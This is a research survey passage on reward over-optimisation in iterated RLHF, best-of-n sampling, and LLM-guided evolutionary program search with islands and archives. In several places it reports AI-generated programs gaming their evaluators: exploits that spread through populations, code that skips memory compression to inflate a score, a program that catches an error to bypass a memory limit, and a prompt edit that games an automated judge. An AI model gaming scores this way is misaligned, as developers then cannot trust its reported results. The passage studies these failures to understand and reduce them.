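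Preferences may also shift as people get used to a model's outputs, which is the subject of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). The paper also describes work on several models that train on each other's outputs, where the interaction can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of people's choices.

### Fresh labels between rounds

A developer can retrain the reward model to stop the same errors from returning. Meta collected new human comparisons throughout the Llama 2 project and scored each round's candidates with its best reward model at the time. It also checked the results with a more general reward model, saw no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging, and suspected that the repeated updates had helped.

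Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from that reward model. They repeated this four times with a small language model of 410 million parameters and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each iteration, the latest language model generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters labelled them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new proxy.

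Over-optimisation became milder with each iteration. In the first iteration, the gold reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three iterations, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more labels, since the fourth proxy had four times as many as the first. But proxies trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first one, so labels on the current model's outputs help even when the number of labels stays the same. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the proxies so far did no better than using the latest one, though ensembles improved considerably at 160 million.

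The language model's starting point in each iteration also mattered. Going back to the base model every time and passing on only the labels was the most robust option. Continuing from the latest model was the worst. It over-optimised again in the second iteration, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest model gave steady improvement but couldn't recover runs that had already over-optimised badly. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in a method that trains directly on comparisons. If each round measures change from the last model, that model's errors carry over into the next round's objective and can grow.

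Going back to the base model resets the exponent in the n^T identity. The winners no longer train the next model, so selection pressure doesn't build up across rounds.

However, fresh labels help less when most answers share the same flaw, because a comparison provides information only about features that differ between the two answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) retrained reward models over five iterations to remove a bias that the language model had learned to exploit. By the end of an iteration, nearly every answer had the bias, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers and could not teach the reward model to penalise it. The bias grew as fast in the second and third iterations as in the first. It was largely under control by the fifth, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

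Retraining a reward model can make its errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the next reward model learns from the language model's outputs, so it may learn to reinforce the errors that the language model is exploiting. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. They propose adding a penalty to the language model's training that accounts for how its outputs will change the next reward model, and they report better results than standard iterated RLHF with a Llama model of about a billion parameters.

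### A prediction from 2022

Gao and colleagues had predicted how much iterated RLHF should help. In their formula for reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal parts and retrains the reward model before each one. Each part gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b log d) + b d log k

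The extra gain is bd log k. A single run's gain is bd at the distance where it peaks, so the formula predicts 1.69 times as much gain there with two iterations, 2.10 times with three and 2.39 times with four. The third and fourth iterations add less than the second, which fits the flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw.

The details of the prediction fit less well. Gao and colleagues assumed that a and b stay the same in every iteration and that the distances add up. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the base model in each iteration, the distances did not add up. If a and b had also stayed the same, every iteration would have traced the same curve, with no gain. The improvement must therefore have come from better reward models, which the prediction leaves out.

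Continuing from the latest model is closer to what Gao and colleagues had in mind, and it did worst. But each iteration ran for 6,000 training steps, long enough to over-optimise, whereas their prediction is about dividing a fixed distance into shorter stretches. So the experiment supports diminishing returns but doesn't test the b d log k term. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail beyond some number of iterations, because it breaks down at very short distances.

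### Less variety, with or without over-optimisation

Repeated selection tends to make outputs more alike. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. After training, it solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 doubles to 40%, but its pass@10 falls to 50%.

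The average correctness of a single answer has doubled, so if that is the true reward, this is not over-optimisation. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that variety can disappear even when the checker makes no mistakes. Training can only reinforce correct solutions that turn up in the sample, and common solutions turn up more often. If a model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 2% of the time, four draws include the first method in 59% of cases and the second in 8%. When both are rewarded, the common method also gains more probability. They propose an extra reward for rare correct solutions and report that it improves both pass@1 and pass@k.

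A model's outputs can also become less varied when training uses no reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions and sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. As training continued, the model produced fewer different answers and sequences of calculations, until it concentrated on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

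Repeating self-training seems to add to the loss. *DIVE* (2025) compared ordinary repeated self-training with one designed to preserve variety. Ordinary self-training produced less varied outputs on all six measures, and the gap widened with each iteration. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025) ran three iterations of self-training on mathematics with three models, and performance under the standard methods collapsed in the first or second iteration.

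The evidence for a loss of variety is mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models and found no consistent loss. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1, and where they fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. Whether variety falls therefore seems to depend on the training method and how long it runs.

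Less variety and over-optimisation can also occur together. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the latest model, it over-optimised early on, and prolonged training made its outputs less varied. By the third iteration the reward model was better, but the outputs were too similar to give it much to choose between. Going back to the base model restores the original variety, which may partly explain why that approach worked best.

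## How a language model differs from a population with fixed mutation

Most results on takeover and premature convergence assume that new members of a population inherit from the last generation's winners, and that the mutation operator stays the same throughout selection. How well a language model fits this description depends on what the developer does with the selected outputs. Best-of-n involves no inheritance. Retraining on the winners introduces inheritance, but it also changes how the model produces new candidates, for every prompt at once. In a third option, prompt revision, the developer leaves the weights unchanged, edits the instructions that accompany every request, and keeps the edits that raise the score.

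| | Evolutionary algorithm | Best-of-n | Retraining on winners | Prompt revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do new candidates inherit from winners? | Yes | No | Yes, through the weights | Yes, through the instructions |
| Does selection change how variation arises? | No, if mutation is fixed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does selection on one task affect other tasks? | No | No | Yes | Yes, wherever the instructions apply |

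### Draws without descendants

Best-of-n draws every candidate independently from the same model, so a high score on one draw doesn't make similar outputs more likely on the next. The candidates form no lineages, so none can take over as one could in a population whose members reproduce.

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a fault that always earns the top score. A developer who runs best-of-16 on 1,000 prompts will get one or two of these outputs, and one or two more on the next 1,000. Tournaments of 16 in a population of 1,000 exert the same selection pressure, but copies of a single faulty individual would fill that population in about three generations.

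In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best become parents. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that exploits of the scoring also spread through these populations. In the worst run of a task about scheduling database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search worthless. Its remedy is to have a separate AI agent inspect each program's code and to bar any program that exploits the scoring from becoming a parent.

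Best-of-n can still return an exploit, since the exploit only has to turn up once among the n draws, but it can't build on exploits or on good ideas. The value of inheritance therefore depends on how much a task benefits from gradual improvement. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same budget of generated text. Evolutionary search won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all concerned the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good program kept improving results there, while on the other tasks a fresh program was almost as good. On tasks like those, inheritance brings little benefit and still lets exploits spread.

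Draws from a language model don't have to be independent. A developer can ask for several different candidates in one reply, so that the model has the earlier ones in context when it writes the later ones. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked for up to seven programs per call and compared this with separate calls that used the same context. On one mathematical problem, where lower values are better, joint calls reached an average of 0.331 after about 800 programs and separate calls reached 0.347. A fixed mutation operator can't coordinate siblings like this, because it changes each child without reference to the others. The formulas for best-of-n assume independent draws, so they don't cover candidates written together in one reply.

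### Retraining changes where candidates come from

Fixed mutation keeps reintroducing what selection removes, at the same rate in every generation, whereas retraining a language model makes the losing outputs less likely to be generated again. If each model reproduces the winners of best-of-4 exactly, an output with a median score becomes half as likely after one round, about 2,000 times less likely after two, and more than 10^17 times less likely after three. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so training doesn't strictly delete anything. In practice, though, an output can become too rare ever to appear. If the reward model was wrong about that output, more sampling from the latest model won't bring it back. A developer who has kept the original weights can recover the lost variety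 by sampling from them again.

The same process can make rare outputs common. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million and always gets the top score. Best-of-40 from the original model returns it on about one prompt in 25,000. Ten rounds of best-of-4 also use 40 draws per prompt, but with exact refitting they would raise the exploit's share to 65%.

Real training can only reinforce an exploit that turns up in the samples. With four draws per prompt, the chance that this exploit appears in the first round is 0.4% with 1,000 training prompts and 98% with a million. The number of training prompts therefore matters much as population size does. A larger training run samples more of the rare high scorers, including those that the reward model scores too highly.

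The cross-entropy method, which also changes how it generates candidates, is therefore a closer model of repeated fine-tuning than any population with fixed mutation.

### One set of weights for every prompt

An engineer who evolves timetables and lenses keeps a separate population for each, so a mistake in scoring the timetables doesn't affect the lenses. A language model, however, uses the same weights for recipes and legal questions. Suppose a reward model scores long recipes too highly but scores legal answers correctly. Best-of-n would make only the recipes longer. Training on the selected outputs might make the legal answers longer too, even though no legal answer received a higher score for its length.

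Transfer can also reduce the fault. If the reward model favours long recipes but rejects long legal answers, the training data contains both patterns, and the language model may learn to match length to the kind of prompt. The risk is greatest for kinds of prompt missing from the training data, because the model has no examples of them to correct the habit.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, by Vansh Wahi, describes how one scoring error can act through selection, weight updates and prompt revision. If the scorer overrates length, selection keeps the long candidates, training makes the model wordier, and prompt revision may add an instruction to elaborate. Selection affects only the current answer, whereas training and prompt revision also affect answers to later inputs. Wahi argues this from how the methods work and reports no new experiments on language models.

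The one measurement cited in the comparison comes from Wahi's earlier work on a system in commercial use. A single edit to the system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This is good evidence that a shared instruction can spread a superficial trait across many inputs, but it doesn't show whether a trait rewarded on one kind of prompt spreads to another.

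Wahi also calculates an example with five possible outputs. The most common has a probability of 50% and a true reward of 0, and the rarest has a probability of 0.5% and a true reward of 0.1. In one version the proxy reward is highest for the rarest output, and in the other it is highest for the most common one. Wahi models weight updates as exponential reweighting, and prompt revision as a shift of the probabilities in one fixed direction, up to a set limit. Before selection, the average true reward is 0.31.

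| Method | Rare output overrated: highest true reward | Rare output overrated: strongest setting | Common output overrated: strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to 4,096 draws | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited shift | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limit protects against the rare fault, because the shift can't put much probability on the rarest output, but it doesn't protect against the common fault. With best-of-n, the common fault also lowers true reward straight away, from 0.31 to 0.18 at the second draw.

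How far a method moves the model is an equally poor guide to the harm. In another of Wahi's examples, a change of 0.28 nats reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, while a change of only 0.013 nats in a different direction raises it to 0.40. Wahi therefore declines to rank the three methods by safety. Prompt revision has a practical advantage because people can read and reverse an edit, but even a one-line edit can change behaviour in ways nobody expects from reading it.

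*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, which updates a model's weights, with a baseline that runs an evolutionary search over a small population of written strategies. The search picks two parents in proportion to their fitness, has a language model combine and mutate them, and keeps the highest-scoring strategies. According to Wahi, reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than the baselines that left the weights unchanged. But Wahi warns that a widely cited 25-fold gap comes from a single example about social-media engagement.

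### Language models as mutation operators

Classical mutation changes a program at random, and most random changes break it. A language model proposes changes that resemble the code it was trained on, so they are more likely to work. But the model may keep producing the same few programs.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this tendency without selection. They gave a language model a program written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid, with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". The model returned a mutated version, which became the input for the next step. Each chain ran for 300 steps, and they accepted every valid program without scoring it.

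They counted the distinct programs and distinct structures in each chain. A structure is a program with its particular actions, directions and tests replaced by placeholders, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" gives a new program with the same structure.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 150 chains, from 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. Another 150 chains used a classical operator that replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a random new part. The classical chains visited about 270 programs and 143 structures each. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures. Fewer than 20 structures appeared in 87% of the language-model chains, so over 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a structure already visited. One representative chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

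The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The researchers ran 30 more chains for each of four wordings, with these averages:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
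| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of the gap between the language model and the classical operator comes from the size of the changes. The classical operator can replace most of a program in one step, while three of these instructions call for modest changes. But size can't explain why so few programs appeared within each structure, since a short example program in the paper allows 9,216 combinations of actions, directions and tests without changing its structure.

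Gurkan and colleagues tried seven models with the same four instructions and found that the amount of variation also depended on the model. Over 300 steps, the results ranged from 6 programs and a single structure for Claude Sonnet 4 to 301 programs and 225 structures for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on, which was more than the classical operator produced. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the spread is wide enough to rule out narrow variation as a fixed property of language models. The study looked only at the form of the code, and two programs with the same structure can behave quite differently.

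This loss of variety didn't come from one program outcompeting another or from a small population losing variants by chance, which are the familiar causes in evolutionary algorithms. Mutation normally restores the variety that selection removes, but a language model used for mutation may remove more of it. Weakening selection, the usual remedy for premature convergence, wouldn't fix that, but changing the instruction or the model might.

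Feedback from a search can also move a model away from the outputs it produces by default. In *LLEMA*, Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to propose new materials with required properties. When they simply asked the model for candidates, 95.3% were already in existing databases. A memory of earlier successes and failures cut this to 58.3%, an evolutionary search with several islands cut it to 25.3%, and adding rules from chemistry cut it to 16.6%. Each step changed several things at once, so the figures don't isolate the contribution of the islands.

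### Islands and archives in program search

Abhyankar and colleagues also varied the number of islands. Each island keeps its own record of successes and failures, and the islands split a fixed number of iterations. With 250 iterations, five islands get about 50 each and ten get about 25. The table gives the percentage of proposed materials that met all the requirements.

| Islands | Wide-bandgap semiconductors | High-k dielectrics | Acoustic substrates | Hard, stiff ceramics |
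|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 59.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 16.2 |

Five islands did best on three of the four tasks, and ten did slightly better on the fourth. Abhyankar and colleagues explain this as a balance between exploring several directions and leaving each island enough iterations to refine what it finds. But the figures for five islands are identical to those in the paper's main results, even though the text describes the island comparison as a separate test with relaxed requirements. If the settings differed, that may explain part of the advantage of five islands. Ten islands did better than one on all four tasks, and that comparison doesn't depend on the five-island figures.

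Many program searches add an archive, which sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind. The most common method, MAP-Elites, uses a grid whose axes might be program length and memory use. The search compares a new program only with the one already in its cell, so a long program can stay in the archive even if every short one scores higher.

Islands and archives do not guarantee variety when the same language model supplies all the candidates. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolved algorithms for cosmology, used both and credits them with preserving several lines of programs. Yet in several early runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs.

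*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether using different models would help. Its programs fought each other in Core War, a game played inside a simulated computer. One search used a single archive and about 250 model calls per round. The others split the same number of calls among four linked searches, which exchanged their champions after each round. The single search filled 63.0% of the cells in its archive. Four searches with the same model together filled 59.0%, and four with different models filled 80.6%.

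The exchanged champions help to explain the difference. When all four searches used GPT-5.2, only 9% of the champions a search received belonged in a cell it had not yet filled. In the mixed group, 45% did for the search that used GPT-5.2. Splitting a population added little variety here unless the parts also had different sources of variation. It is less certain that the mixed group produced better champions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best champions beat or tied with 85% of a set of human-written programs in the mixed group and 82.5% in the uniform one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

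The way islands exchange members also affects the results. *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used six islands to evolve methods for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. When two islands held similar programs, the best program of one replaced the worst program of the other. When their programs differed, the language model passed on only a written summary of the idea, so the receiving island kept its own approach. Random migration gave worse results on all three problems in the comparison. With random migration, routes through 50 cities were 8.0% longer than the best possible, compared with 4.8% for TIDE's method, but with 200 cities the difference almost disappeared.

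The choice of starting programs had a smaller effect in *TurboEvolve*. Yang and colleagues grouped programs from earlier runs by similarity and gave each island its own group, along with a few strong programs from the other groups. This made little difference compared with random allocation when the pool included excellent programs, but it gave better results after the researchers removed the best fifth.

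Almost all these experiments used a computed evaluator, which runs a program and measures the result. LLEMA is a partial exception, because neural networks estimated many of its materials' properties. Computed evaluators can have loopholes, but each is usually a specific omission that an engineer can fix. A learned reward model has many small errors spread over features such as length and tone. Evidence that islands help a search with a computed evaluator therefore doesn't show that they would delay over-optimisation of a learned reward.

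### Would population structure delay over-optimisation?

Splitting a population into islands slows the spread of an exploit, as it does for any good solution in a classical island model, but it may not make the search less likely to return one. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding an exploit with its whole budget. In a single population, the exploit would then take over. If the budget is divided equally among ten islands that never exchange members, each has a chance of about 1%, so the chance that at least one finds the exploit is still about 10%. A developer who returns the highest-scoring candidate from all the islands will therefore return the exploit about as often as with a single population.

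Separate islands help because a developer who checks each island's winner with human readers or an answer key can discard the one that uses the exploit and keep one from the other nine islands that doesn't. In a single population, there may be no such candidate left. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* dropped three runs because every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit. Separate islands might have preserved some programs without the exploit in those runs, if migration had been slow enough.

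This argument assumes that exploits are rare and that islands find them independently. But a shared reward model makes the same errors on every island, and a shared language model tends to propose the same candidates. If an exploit is easy to reach, every island may find it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports four searches, each with different settings and 9 to 12 islands, for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model can drop from its working memory. Two of the searches reached the same inflated score of 95.6 through a coding error that left the memory uncompressed. The evaluator did not check the output's length, so it ranked these programs highest. After the researchers fixed the fault, the best scores from those two searches were 68.2 and 27.0.

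Those two searches were completely separate, the most isolation any island model can provide, and both still found the exploit. But the experiment didn't vary the number of islands on its own, so we can't tell whether fewer islands would have found the exploit earlier or later.

There is also some evidence that a wider search finds more exploits. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, exploits were more frequent and subtler when a language model could rewrite a whole file than when it was limited to small edits. In one case, an undefined memory limit triggered an error, and the generated program bypassed the limit by catching the error and carrying on.

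Nian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RankEvolve*, offer a milder example. They evolved formulas for ranking search results, selected them on 12 collections of documents, and tested them on 16 others. After 200 steps, giving the model complete freedom over the code instead of a set of fixed components raised the score on the first 12 from 43.3 to 44.4, but the gain didn't carry over to the other 16, where the score was slightly lower, at 51.2 instead of 51.3. This is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation, because both scores use the same measure of quality. By 300 steps, though, the score on the other 16 had risen to 52.2.

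Archives may be particularly risky with learned reward models because archives are designed to keep unusual candidates, and reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike their training data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which an archive-based search used a learned reward model as its fitness function and ended up favouring candidates that the reward model scored wrongly. The archive didn't prevent over-optimisation in that case, but without a comparison run we can't tell whether the archive delayed it.

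Giving each island its own reward model would make the lines more independent. A candidate that exploited one reward model would then lose its advantage when it migrated. The method would in effect spread an ensemble over the islands, so the errors that all the reward models share would remain.

A direct test of population structure would compare a single population with several islands, using the same language model, learned reward model and number of calls in both cases, and track the true reward of the winners as selection continued. None of these studies did this, and there seems to be no published test of this kind, although a recent one would be easy to miss.

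LLEMA comes closest, because it varied the number of islands and took part of its score from learned models. Abhyankar and colleagues checked 150 successful candidates with detailed physical calculations, and 144 met the requirements. That is reassuring about the learned models, but the result wasn't reported separately for one, five and ten islands. The score also did little to reward extreme predictions. For a property that has to be at least 2.5, for instance, it stops rising once the predicted value reaches 5. An ordinary reward model has no such ceiling, so even a breakdown by number of islands would be weak evidence of how long islands could delay over-optimisation in best-of-n or fine-tuning.
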